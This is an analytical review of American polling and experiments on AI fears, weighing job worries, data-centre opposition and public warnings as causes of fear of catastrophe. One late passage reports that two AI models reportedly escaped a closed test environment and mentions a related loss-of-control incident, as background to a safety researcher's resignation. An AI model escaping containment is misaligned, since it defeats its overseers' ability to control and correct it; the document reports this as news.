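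Job fears vary more with AI use than with education. Among people who use AI at work every day, 54% worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who don't use it at all. A simple view of self-interest would predict the opposite, since AI can presumably do some of the daily users' work. Anthropic suggests that experience teaches people how to work with AI and shows them its limits. But people who use AI daily both at work and at home were less worried about every harm on the list, and many of them are enthusiasts who try new technology early, so they may worry less simply because they like AI.

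The link between education and fear of losing work to AI isn't the same everywhere. *Will AI Take My Job?* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed the answers of 48,403 people in 16 Latin American countries between 2017 and 2023, and found that less educated people were more afraid of losing work to AI and robots. Most of those answers predate ChatGPT, and the questions mention robots, which people may associate with factories.

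The best test would use people's actual occupations. Researchers have scored occupations by how many of their tasks AI can do, so they could check whether paralegals fear a catastrophe more than plumbers with similar politics and similar trust in companies. None of the surveys above did this. In three survey experiments reported in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), the political scientist Baobao Zhang told American workers about the effects of automation. The information convinced them that automation threatened jobs but didn't change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. As in Sears and Funk's research on self-interest, a threat to people's livelihoods affected their other opinions less than one might expect. But Zhang measured policy preferences, and beliefs about catastrophe could respond differently.

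*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that workers who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment in general. The link was about equally strong among the American public and the staff of Anthropic, where the research took place, even though the two groups had very different expectations. Over half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least four fifths of the work they do now, compared with only one in 20 American workers.

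Belief in rapid AI progress is another possible common cause of the two fears, separate from distrust or temperament. Anyone who thinks AI will improve very quickly should expect it to take over much of their own work and other people's. They should also find it easier to believe that AI could escape human control, since that requires a very capable system. This explains the link more simply than the jobs explanation, in which people seem to generalise from their own prospects to everyone's. To rule out belief in rapid progress as the cause, a researcher would have to compare people who expect AI to become equally capable but who have different amounts to lose.

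### Concern for society outweighs concern for oneself

The Clearer Thinking survey asked people how concerned they were about AI's effects on their own lives and on society. Of the respondents, 54% gave the same answer to both questions, 43% were more concerned about society, and 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives.

People worry more about AI's effects on society than on themselves, which is some evidence against the view that their worries are mainly self-interested. But ordinary optimism may explain part of the gap, because people tend to think that accidents and illnesses will happen to somebody else. And people who worry about society may well be thinking of mass unemployment.

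Most Americans over 65 have retired and have no job for AI to take, so their views help test whether fear for jobs explains wider concern about AI. In June 2026 they were the age group least likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but the most likely to be more concerned than excited about AI. Jo similarly reports particularly high AI anxiety among retired people and the over-60s, and attributes it to unfamiliarity with the technology. Rafe and colleagues found that people over 65 were about half as likely as those aged 30 to 49 to be in the calmest group, but also less likely to be in the most alarmed one. Unease about AI seems widespread but not extreme among older Americans, and fear of losing their own jobs can't be the main reason for it.

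### Do the two fears rise together?

Pew's surveys are the best source on trends because they use random samples and repeat the same questions. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) breaks the results down by age. The first two columns of figures give the share of people who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and the last gives the share who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years.

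| Age | Concerned, Dec 2022 to Aug 2023 | Concerned, Aug 2024 to June 2026 | Expect fewer jobs, Aug 2024 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29% → 42% (+13) | 39% → 55% (+16) | 61% → 73% (+12) |
| 30–49 | 34% → 48% (+14) | 47% → 51% (+4) | 66% → 74% (+8) |
| 50–64 | 43% → 59% (+16) | 56% → 47% (−9) | 69% → 72% (+3) |
| 65 and over | 45% → 61% (+16) | 59% → 59% (0) | 58% → 63% (+5) |
| All adults | 38% → 52% (+14) | 51% → 52% (+1) | 64% → 71% (+7) |

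Almost all of the increase in concern came in the eight months after December 2022, when ChatGPT was a few weeks old. People heard a lot about AI in those months, including predictions of mass unemployment and the statement by scientists and company leaders about extinction, so we can't tell from the timing alone which of these mattered. But concern rose at least as much among people over 65 as among people in their twenties. If the main cause had been fear for one's own job, concern should have risen more among the young than among the retired.

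Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) can't show whether expectations about jobs jumped at the same time, because the jobs question has results from only two dates, August 2024 and June 2026. Between them, the share of adults expecting fewer jobs rose by seven points, while the share more concerned than excited about AI rose by one. The public as a whole became gloomier about work without becoming noticeably more negative about AI.

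Across age groups, however, the increases followed the same order on both questions. Adults under 30 had the largest increase, followed by people aged 30 to 49, those over 65, and those aged 50 to 64. Four groups would fall into the same order by chance only one time in 24. The smaller differences are within the margin of error, so the exact order may be luck, but the rise among young adults is too large to dismiss. Young adults are also just starting their careers, so they should be the most worried if the jobs explanation is right.

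This is some of the best evidence for the more modest claim that jobs account for much of the public's hostility to AI. The August 2024 data give that claim a little more support. Of the six specific worries that Rafe and colleagues examined, job loss was the most closely associated with being more concerned than excited, at 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.20 to 0.24 for the others. Still, other factors must also affect concern, because people aged 50 to 64 became slightly more likely to expect job losses but much less likely to be more concerned than excited.

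Unlike these figures, YouGov's question about AI ending the human race measures fear of catastrophe. Liberals have become much more concerned about this since 2023 while conservatives haven't, so the two are now 17 points apart. Americans are much less divided over job loss, which worried 67% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans in Anthropic's survey. If fear of extinction came mostly from fear for jobs, one would expect the two sides to be about as close on extinction as they are on jobs. This comparison is only suggestive, because liberals and Democrats aren't quite the same people and the surveys asked different questions.

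Meanwhile, expectations about work worsened quickly. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who thought AI would reduce job opportunities rose by 14 points between April 2025 and March 2026, and the share of workers who feared for their own jobs rose by nine. YouGov has asked workers twice a year since January 2021 how worried they are that their own work could be automated, and Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) charts the results. There are far fewer comparable figures on fear of catastrophe, so it is difficult to match the two trends month by month.

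The timing rules out the whole public turning against AI a little more each time the outlook for jobs gets worse, but not a slower or more limited effect. Someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 could have become far more frightened since without changing their answer to Pew's question. Job fears might also take years to affect what people believe about catastrophe, or affect only people who have heard the warnings.

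Pew's existing data could show whether people who started to expect fewer jobs also became more concerned about AI. Pew draws its respondents from a standing panel and asked about both jobs and general concern in August 2024 and June 2026, so a researcher could compare the answers of people who responded both times. If the next round included a question about catastrophe, the same method could show which fear tends to come first.

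## Whether opposition to data centres follows views of AI

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) compares a survey of about 1,300 American adults in February and March 2026 with a second one in June and July. The second survey included 1,241 people who had also answered the first. Both asked about local data centres, AI's effect on the country over the next ten years, and regulation, so researchers can check whether the same people's views on these subjects changed together.

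### Four months in 2026

Opposition to data centres rose sharply, while the other views barely changed. The full results are in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The last column gives the average change among people who answered both times, with a range that allows for chance. If the range includes zero, there may have been no change.

| Share of American adults who | February–March | June–July | Change in points, same people |
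|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% | +12.5 (9.0 to 16.1) |
| Support new data centres in their area | 21% | 14% | −7.1 (−10.1 to −4.0) |
| Expect AI's impact on the US to be negative | 42% | 39% | −1.4 (−5.1 to 2.3) |
| Say the government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% | +3.4 (−0.3 to 7.1) |

If objecting to a data centre leads people to dislike AI, the rise in opposition should also have raised the share of people who expect AI to do harm. At the top of the range, that share rose by 2.3 points, while opposition rose by about 12.5. So at most about one in five new opponents can have turned against AI as a result, unless something else was making people more positive about AI in the same months. People who were already negative don't seem to have become more so either, since 22% expected a "very negative" impact in spring and 21% in summer.

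The result also poses a problem for the opposite account, in which anxiety about AI leads people to oppose data centres. If people didn't become more anxious about AI, growing anxiety can't explain the rise in opposition. But existing anxiety could still lead to new opposition as people learn about data centres. Someone who disliked AI in March may have had no opinion about data centres until June, when she heard that one was planned nearby and that it would be used for AI.

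If that happened a lot, opposition should have risen most among people who were already negative about AI. The breakdown by age and party shows little sign of this. Opposition rose by 16 points among people over 65, the age group least negative about AI, and by 12 among under-30s, the most negative. It rose by 15 points among Republicans and 12 among Democrats, though Democrats are a little more negative about AI. Differences this small could easily be chance, and a direct test would compare individuals. In a related test, the center found that how much people used AI in spring did not predict whether they opposed data centres in summer.

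The survey also compared heavy users of AI with people who hadn't used it in the past month. In summer, 54% of non-users expected AI to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users, and the gap remained after the researchers accounted for party, age, education, income and several other characteristics. But the two groups opposed a local data centre at nearly the same rate, 64% of non-users and 60% of heavy users.

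The survey is too small to rule out a strong link between views of AI and views of data centres. Suppose people who are negative about AI were 30 percentage points more likely to oppose a data centre, which would be a strong link. Non-users are 25 points more likely than heavy users to be negative about AI, so their opposition to data centres should be 7 or 8 points higher. The observed difference was 4 points, with a margin of error of nearly 10, so the true difference could be that large.

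The survey also didn't ask about catastrophe. Someone who thinks AI will do about as much good as harm over the next ten years, as 35% did in summer, can still think it might eventually kill everyone. And four months may be too short for a local dispute to change people's views of a whole technology. Still, the survey is the best available evidence on the data-centre explanation, and its results went against that explanation in the months when they were most likely to support it.

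### The reasons opponents give

Gallup asked about data centres for the first time in March 2026, in a telephone poll of 1,000 adults. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reported that 71% opposed having one built in their area, 48% of them strongly (as a share of all adults). Only 53% opposed a nuclear power plant. In April, Gallup asked people in a separate web survey to explain their view in their own words. Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes*, Zeale and The Washington Times (2026) give the shares for the main reasons:

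| Reason for opposing a local data centre | Share of opponents |
|---|---|
| Use of water, energy, land and other resources | 50% |
| Quality of life, including traffic and property values | 22% |
| Cost of living, including utility bills | 20% |
| Pollution, including noise | 16% |
| General dislike or distrust of AI | 14% |
| Specific worries about AI, such as misuse, privacy and over-reliance | 13% |
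| AI replacing workers | 12% |

People could give several reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Between 14% and 39% of opponents mentioned AI, depending on how many gave more than one of the three reasons about it. Most opponents therefore explained their view without mentioning AI, and only about one in eight mentioned jobs. Extinction and loss of control aren't among the main reasons, though some people may have had them in mind when they said they distrusted AI.

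The blogger Andy Masley thinks people should take such answers at face value. He argues that the backlash is about data centres and what people believe about them, and that any movement hoping to use it would be wrong to assume secret motives. This fits the Gallup results well. Anonymous survey answers are also less open to the usual doubt about planning hearings, that people choose arguments the council can act on. But when the question is about a data centre, a respondent who dislikes AI and also worries about the water supply will probably mention the water.

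Gallup's comparisons between groups, which don't rely on people's accounts of their own motives, support the same conclusion. Among adults who worry about the quality of the environment, 78% opposed a local data centre, compared with 52% of those who don't. The gap was much smaller for worry about the supply and price of energy (73% against 65%). Democrats are more likely than Republicans to worry about the environment, so party probably explains some of the environmental gap.

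### Judging a data centre like a factory

Electricity prices get a lot of attention in the political debate, but they seem to matter less than one might expect. Stephen Ansolabehere, a political scientist at Harvard, designed a survey of 1,000 Americans that YouGov ran in November 2025. It asked whether they would support four kinds of project nearby, and what each would do to electricity prices, pollution, long-term jobs, economic growth and the community's quality of life. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) gives the average support for each project, on a scale where 0 is strong opposition, 0.5 is neutral and 1 is strong support:

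| Project | Average support |
|---|---|
| E-commerce warehouse | 0.61 |
| Car factory | 0.57 |
| Data centre | 0.51 |
| Petrochemical plant | 0.37 |

Two-thirds of people thought a data centre would raise electricity prices and 58% thought it would increase pollution, but nearly two-thirds thought it would create long-term jobs.

People who thought a data centre would lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them. When Ansolabehere compared people who agreed about pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life, the effect of price expectations shrank by about half. People who expect higher bills also tend to expect noise, dirt and few jobs, and those expectations explained part of the difference in support. Quality of life was nearly three times as important as anything else he measured. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't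 top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) puts it at only twice as important as electricity prices, but the order is the same.

But "quality of life" may predict opposition so well because someone who says a data centre would make her town a worse place to live has nearly said that she opposes it. Sjöberg found the same problem in some explanations of the fear of nuclear power. None of the five beliefs was about AI, so the survey couldn't have detected an effect of views about AI. Someone who thinks a data centre will be used to train AI to do her children's jobs might well answer that it would harm life in the community.

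The survey does show that Americans in late 2025 saw a data centre as a fairly ordinary industrial project, with 40% in favour of one in their area and 32% against. Concern about AI was already widespread, but few people can have been using data centres as a symbol of everything they disliked about it.

### From ordinary project to least wanted

Within a year, data centres had fallen to the bottom of such lists. In September, a survey reported in Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026) asked people about ten kinds of development. It found that 26% supported a new data centre in their community and 46% opposed it, while 35% supported a new power plant or electrical infrastructure. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner cites polling by Heatmap Pro, the research arm of a climate news site, in which Americans were more likely to support a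 coal power plant near them than an AI data centre.

Heatmap's earlier polls show that opposition grew quickly. In the first, 43% would have supported a data centre near their home and 42% would have opposed it. Opposition rose to 51% in the second poll and 71% in the third, nine months after the first, as Gizmodo's *Americans Have Grown Dramatically Anti-Data Center in Just Months, Survey Finds* reports.

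A coal plant pollutes the air far more than a data centre that draws its power from the grid, so the buildings' physical effects do not easily explain this ranking. People may now object to what the buildings are for. Masley would answer that people act on their beliefs about data centres, true or not, and that these beliefs can change quickly. In January 2026, 67% of Americans who had heard a lot about data centres called them mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little, according to Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers’ impact are more negative* (2026). People who already dislike data centres may also read more about them, but news coverage would explain a fast change better than attitudes to AI would, since those attitudes hardly moved.

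### Signs that AI has something to do with it

Several pollsters have nevertheless concluded that opposition to data centres is partly about AI. Public First (2026), which ran the September survey with a technology think tank, found that people who believe AI is bad for society are considerably more opposed to data centres. It called attitudes to AI "critical". The same survey found that resources matter most to people inclined to oppose a data centre. When asked which kind of data centre they would choose to have, people gave more weight to water use than to permanent jobs.

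In Texas, the groups most opposed to data centres also tend to be the gloomiest about AI. Henson (2026), in *Texans’ Opposition to Data Centers Aligns with Their Ambivalence Toward AI*, reports the following from a June 2026 poll:

| Texans | Oppose a data centre in their community | Expect AI to harm the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Rural | 62% | 55% |
| Suburban | 60% | 54% |
| Urban | 45% | 36% |
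| Democrats | 71% | 61% |
| Independents | 62% | 47% |
| Republicans | 44% | 40% |

Henson thinks scepticism about AI is probably adding to the opposition, including among people who have no direct experience of data centres. That is plausible, but a group can be both more sceptical of AI and more opposed to data centres without the same individuals holding both views. Developers are also planning most new data centres in rural areas, which gives rural Texans a reason to object whatever they think of AI. And opposition to data centres could be making people sceptical of AI, although the Annenberg panel makes this less likely.

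Milltown Partners, which advises AI labs, polled 6,872 registered voters in May 2026. Their attitudes to AI and big technology companies predicted opposition to data centres better than living near one did, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition to New Data Center Projects* (2026). But living near a data centre makes so little difference that these attitudes could be a better predictor and still be a weak one. It would be more informative to compare how well attitudes to AI and beliefs about water, noise and bills predict opposition.

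In the same poll, Axios reported, 49% supported a moratorium on new data centres, but only 34% would oppose one near their home. So at least 15% of voters supported a moratorium but didn't object to a data centre nearby, whereas a NIMBY in the strict sense supports construction in general but opposes it nearby. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026), a poll from April, found that support did fall when voters considered their own communities, but fewer than four in ten supported building data centres even nationally.

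People who want a national pause on building data centres have a broader reason than keeping one off their own street, but they aren't necessarily worried about AI. They may expect data centres in the next county to raise their electricity bills, or want better rules before construction continues.

The *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, makes the boldest claim. It describes a randomised experiment that compared data centres with warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. It concludes that people judge the other three by the facility's pros and cons, but that in judging a data centre they are "passing judgment on the AI industry at large".

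Because people were randomly assigned, this is better evidence than a correlation would be that they think differently about data centres. Random assignment alone can't show that the AI industry is the reason, which depends on how the researchers interpreted the answers. Even if they are right, someone can think AI companies are greedy and get too many tax breaks without fearing the technology, and may find the idea of a machine takeover silly. Opposition on those grounds would fit the distrust explanation better than the idea that fear of AI drives opposition to data centres.

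The National Security Institute's earlier survey, the *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. It asked about 3,200 adults in June how they felt about a local data centre, and 65% were opposed. Opponents most often used the words "water", "resources" and "environment" to explain why. The survey also asked how far five factors, including AI development, had influenced people. Close to 80% of supporters and a similar share of opponents said they had considered all five, so it is hard to tell from the answers which one mattered.

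The June survey then asked people who didn't support a data centre how large a one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, though 22% said it would take more than $1 million. Someone who opposed a data centre because AI might kill her family would presumably want more than $10,000, unless she thought that one data centre made almost no difference to that danger. The answers are hypothetical, but they suggest that developers could overcome many people's objections with money.

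### Putting "AI" in the question

If people object to data centres because of AI, opposition should be higher when a pollster mentions AI. Researchers could test this by asking a random half of a sample about a "data centre" and the other half about an "AI data centre", in otherwise identical questions.

A February 2026 Echelon Insights poll of 1,002 likely voters isn't this kind of test, though it resembles one. Davis writes in *AI Affects People's Feelings about Data Centers* that support "plummets" when people consider a data centre for AI, falling from 49% to 24% among Republicans. But Echelon asked voters whether they would support a data centre in their community, then asked the same voters whether knowing that it would train AI models would make them more or less likely to support it. A Republican who supports data centres whatever their purpose could sensibly answer that it makes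 no difference, and so not be counted in the 24%. The low figures do show that few people see AI training as a reason to support a data centre.

Echelon also asked about promises that developers could make, such as paying the full cost of their electricity, replacing more water than they use and training local workers. In nearly every group, at least half responded favourably. These promises don't address the risks of AI, so the responses are some evidence that local effects matter a lot, although people tend to respond favourably to promises in polls.

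Mentioning AI in a poll question seems to make little difference to opposition to data centres, though comparing different polls gives only a rough idea. Gallup's March question mentioned AI and had no neutral option, and 71% were opposed. Annenberg's question that month didn't mention AI and let people say they neither supported nor opposed a data centre, and 49% were opposed. But among people who took a side, opposition was 72% in Gallup's poll and 70% in Annenberg's. In June, the Virginia survey, which mentioned AI and offered a "no opinion" answer, found 65% opposed, close to Annenberg's 61%. However, Annenberg's respondents were answering a series of questions about AI, so they may have been thinking about it anyway.

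Another pair of polls suggests a much larger effect. In December 2025, a month after Ansolabehere's survey, YouGov polled 2,247 registered voters for the California Institute of Technology. Clark and Halsey (2026) report in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* that more than 60% opposed a data centre in their area, about twice the share in Ansolabehere's survey. The Caltech respondents first read that a very large data centre "used for training AI" had used 11.5 million gallons of water and about 110 gigawatt hours of electricity in a month. The mention of AI or the two alarming numbers could explain the difference.

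Clark and Halsey did include an experiment, but it tested whether putting the water and electricity figures in context changed opposition. A random third of respondents also read that the water would fill 17 Olympic swimming pools or supply seven golf courses for a month, and another third read that the electricity would power 100,000 homes. Neither comparison changed opposition much. This result counts against some commentators' view that people object to the water use only because they don't know how much other industries use, although the experiment tested just one sentence of context.

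The Caltech and Annenberg surveys also differ on whether people who use AI are more supportive of data centres. In the Caltech survey, moderate and heavy users were about 20% more supportive than others, while in the Annenberg panel use made little difference. The wording may be the reason. Respondents who have just read that a building is for training AI may judge it by their opinion of AI, and people who like using AI will be more favourable. If so, attitudes to AI affect opposition mainly when people are told that a data centre is for AI. But the surveys also differ on whether young people are more or less supportive, so they may have reached different kinds of people.

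None of these polls varied the label at random, and results can differ widely between pollsters. Milltown found 34% opposed in May, while Annenberg found 61% a month or two later. A conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented projects whose features vary at random, would be more reliable. Heering and Voeten's *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support* uses one to study support for data centres in Germany. A similar experiment could vary whether a data centre trains AI models or stores family photographs, while keeping its water use, noise and effect on bills the same.

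### Neighbours, and the fear of catastrophe

About 38% of Americans live within five miles of an operating data centre, according to *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*, an analysis for Pew by Seets and Radde (2026). In a Pew survey of 8,512 adults, these neighbours had much the same views as everyone else on how data centres affect the environment, energy costs and local jobs. They are also no more likely to have heard of data centres. Few opponents in the Milltown poll knew of a data centre near their home, so many people probably live near one without realising it.

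This comparison measures opinions of data centres, so it doesn't show whether people who live near them are more afraid of AI. It does make that less likely, because if living near a data centre doesn't change what people think of data centres, it would have to make them fear AI in some other way. But 87% of existing data centres are in urban areas, and many are older and smaller than the ones people now oppose. Two-thirds of planned data centres are in rural areas, and 39% are in counties with none yet. A very large new building next to a farm could affect its neighbours in ways that an inconspicuous block in a business park doesn't.

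To extend the comparison to fear of AI, Pew could ask the same people how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, and ask those living near planned sites again after construction starts.

The timing makes it unlikely that opposition to data centres produced most of the fear of catastrophe. Nearly half of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about human extinction from AI in 2023, and in October 2025 a majority called the destruction of humanity likely. A month later, only 32% of respondents in Ansolabehere's survey opposed a data centre in their area. The higher figure in the Caltech survey doesn't change this much, because an objection that people formed while reading about 11.5 million gallons of water can't have caused a fear they already had.

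## Whether warnings raise fear of catastrophe on their own

Prominent people were warning that AI might kill everyone well before most Americans had an opinion about data centres, so the warnings came early enough to have caused the fear. Their effect is also easier to test than the effect of layoffs, because researchers can show alarming headlines to a random group and see whether its members become more afraid than people who didn't see them.

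### Alarming headlines, assigned at random

Hoes and Gilardi did this in three studies in 2024, using Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The February study had 3,000 Americans, the May study had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June study had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered all three studies, which means they recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data.

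Participants saw either five headlines with short introductory texts or nothing. One set of headlines was about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about the harm AI does now, and a third about its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the sets would differ in content but not tone.

Participants then rated several outcomes of AI, including existential risks and immediate harms. Depending on the study, they rated whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows the difference in ratings between people who had read the existential headlines and people who had read nothing. An asterisk marks differences that remain statistically significant after correcting for the 69 hypotheses tested.

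| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| The same | 1–10 | | | +0.31 |
| AI is capable of causing immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| The same | 1–10 | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people slightly more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. The rise of 0.28 on the five-point scale is equivalent to 28 people in every 100 moving up one point while the rest stay where they were. Answers on five-point scales often have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of about 1.2, in which case the headlines would move roughly 8 or 9 people in 100 from below a point near the middle of the scale to above it. The effect on the ten-point scale is smaller, at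 about 3% of the scale's length compared with 6% or 7%, and could be due to chance.

For the question about capability, respondents said how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. This wording makes the effect harder to interpret, because someone can accept that AI could destroy humanity but doubt that it will. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem after the first study, so they asked about likelihood and impact separately in the later ones.

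Reading existential headlines did not consistently change concern about immediate harms. In May, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms lower, but the result just missed significance after the correction and did not appear in the larger June study. Participants thought immediate harms, including job losses, were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

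This is good evidence against the literal claim that people who say they fear a catastrophe are only expressing fear for their jobs. Headlines about extinction changed what people believed about extinction, without any change to their jobs or electricity bills. But part of the effect may be a general alarm about AI that affects people's answers to every question, as Finucane and Slovic found for nuclear power. In February, the same headlines also raised belief that AI could cause immediate harms, by about two thirds as much.

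If alarm spreads that easily, fear about jobs could also lead to fear of extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's article discusses only the effects of the existential headlines, but other participants read about immediate harms, and the data are public. Another researcher could test whether reading about those harms made people more inclined to believe in a catastrophe. A better test of the jobs explanation would use headlines about layoffs alone.

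We can't tell from these experiments how much of the public's fear comes from warnings. The effect may have worn off by the next day. On the other hand, by 2024 many of the people who were shown no headlines must already have heard that AI might kill everyone. The experiments therefore measured the effect of five more headlines, which could be much smaller than the effect of hearing the idea for the first time. They also didn't vary who gave the warning, so we can't tell whether people were weighing testimony or just reacting to scary words.

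### Experts who had already made up their minds

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried something similar on people who work with AI. He emailed 1,090 of them, mostly authors of papers at a large AI conference, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading one of four texts:

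- an excerpt in which Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, explains why advanced AI may be hard to control
- "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", Bill Joy's warning about several new technologies
- part of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of the near future
- a news article from WIRED that mentions neither human-level AI nor extinction, for comparison.

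The experts became a little more concerned on average, but the change was small enough to be due to chance, and it hardly mattered which text they had read. They found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. Some disliked the more dramatic material, and one complained that it had "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

Field thinks the texts did so little because experts hold one of two settled views, that AI is a tool people can control or that it is an agent they can't control. This is plausible, but only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. A study that small could easily miss an effect as large as the one on Hoes and Gilardi's participants.

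Field also found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that many sceptics haven't come across the arguments, which is what the warnings explanation would predict. But people already worried about AI are more likely to read about how to supervise it. Field recruited most of the safety researchers in his sample through a fellowship for people who work on AI safety, and they would have both known the term and been worried.

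### Warnings that faded

Public opinion in 2023 and 2024 did not show the large effect one might expect from years of warnings if five headlines have a small one. In YouGov (2023), the April poll of 20,810 adults, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human ...".

Some of the most prominent warnings yet came the following month. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize, left Google to speak freely about the risks, and hundreds of scientists and company leaders signed the statement on extinction. When YouGov repeated the question to 1,989 adults in November, 18% were very concerned and 25% somewhat concerned, a total of 43%, down from 46% in the earlier poll.

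Concern seems to have fallen further over the next year. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a survey from the end of 2024 that asked 1,110 adults an almost identical question and found 36% concerned. This may not be a strict continuation of YouGov's series. The April 2023 figure could also have been unusually high, because a well-known open letter had called for a pause in AI development days earlier. Still, it is hard to find any lasting rise after the warnings of 2023. Andreessen's idea of a moral panic would predict that fear fades when the news moves on, though people may also have felt calmer after a year of using chatbots for homework and emails.

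In the late 2024 survey, 72% said they weren't concerned that they would lose their job or some of their hours to AI, so at most 28% were. But 36% were concerned about the end of the human race. If everyone answered both questions, at least 8% of respondents were concerned about extinction but not about their own work. That is more than a fifth of those concerned about extinction, and the true share could be much higher. Some of them were probably retired, but worry about losing a job would be an odd explanation for a retired person's fear of extinction.

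People who knew more about AI were more worried in those years. In the same survey, concern about extinction was higher, at 49%, among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. In 2023 YouGov had found the same concern among 63% of people who often used AI tools and 37% of people who never did. Early users were probably more likely than others to follow news about AI, and so to hear the warnings. The pattern had apparently reversed by late 2025, when Anthropic's survey found that people who used AI every day, both at work and at home, were less worried about every harm on its list. So using AI doesn't seem to be frightening in itself, and the early users' fear may have come from what they read.

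### Why Coxon's warning spread

When Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026, he accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" and said people building the technology sincerely believed it could kill everyone. Neither claim was new, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four earlier warnings since 2023 by people more senior or better qualified than Coxon.

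Coxon's post was seen far more widely than similar earlier warnings. Jan Leike, who had led safety research at OpenAI, made a very similar complaint when he resigned in May 2024, and his post drew 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", his post had about a million views after 48 hours. Axios put Coxon's at 142 million after about a day and a half. One user can account for several views, and many users live outside the United States, but the gap is far too large for this to explain.

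Colleagues who still worked at Anthropic also backed Coxon in public. They included Evan Hubinger, its head of alignment science, and Joe Benton, a safety researcher who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Politicians from both parties reacted within two days. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, accused the companies of racing to build "a death machine". Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who usually argues for beating China to advanced AI, called the risk "scary as hell".

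Lichtenberg suggests a mild version of the data-centre explanation, in which anger about data centres had prepared the public for Coxon's warning. Hinton's warning came before data centres were a political issue, Sharma's came just as opinion was turning against them, and Coxon's came after months of local fights over them.

The order of events fits, but other things had changed by September. By July, two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed test environment. Another incident, involving OpenAI's systems and the AI platform Hugging Face, had unsettled Washington shortly before Coxon resigned. Both incidents concern whether people can control AI, so they seem more likely than electricity bills to have made his warning believable. The Annenberg panel also gives some reason to doubt that opposition to data centres made people more receptive to his warning, since that opposition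 rose sharply between spring and summer while expectations of AI barely changed.

Lichtenberg's second suggestion is an "availability cascade", a term from the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. In a cascade, an idea seems more plausible each time people hear it, which leads more of them to repeat it. Something trivial can start one, such as an algorithm that happens to promote one post and not another. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience doesn't show whether Coxon was right. The comparison with Leike and Sharma is also harder to learn from, because Coxon may simply have been lucky.

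### The polls of September 2026

Several pollsters asked about AI in the following weeks. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes Public First's poll for Politico. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll for The Economist.

| Poll | Date | Subject of the question | Result |
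|---|---|---|---|
| Politico (2,064 adults, online) | 13–15 September | Risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most worried |
| YouGov for The Economist | 18–21 September | Seriousness of AI's risks | "Very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans |
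| Quinnipiac University Poll (adults) | Published 30 September | Future AI systems potentially threatening human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not at all |

Politico's total of 63% is ten points higher than the 53% who called the destruction of humanity likely in the Yahoo/YouGov poll of October 2025, but the difference is not evidence that Coxon frightened more people. Someone who sees a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe could fairly call the risk "moderate" and the event unlikely, so the two polls could have given these results even if nobody had changed their mind. The older poll does show that the belief was already widespread 11 months before Coxon resigned.

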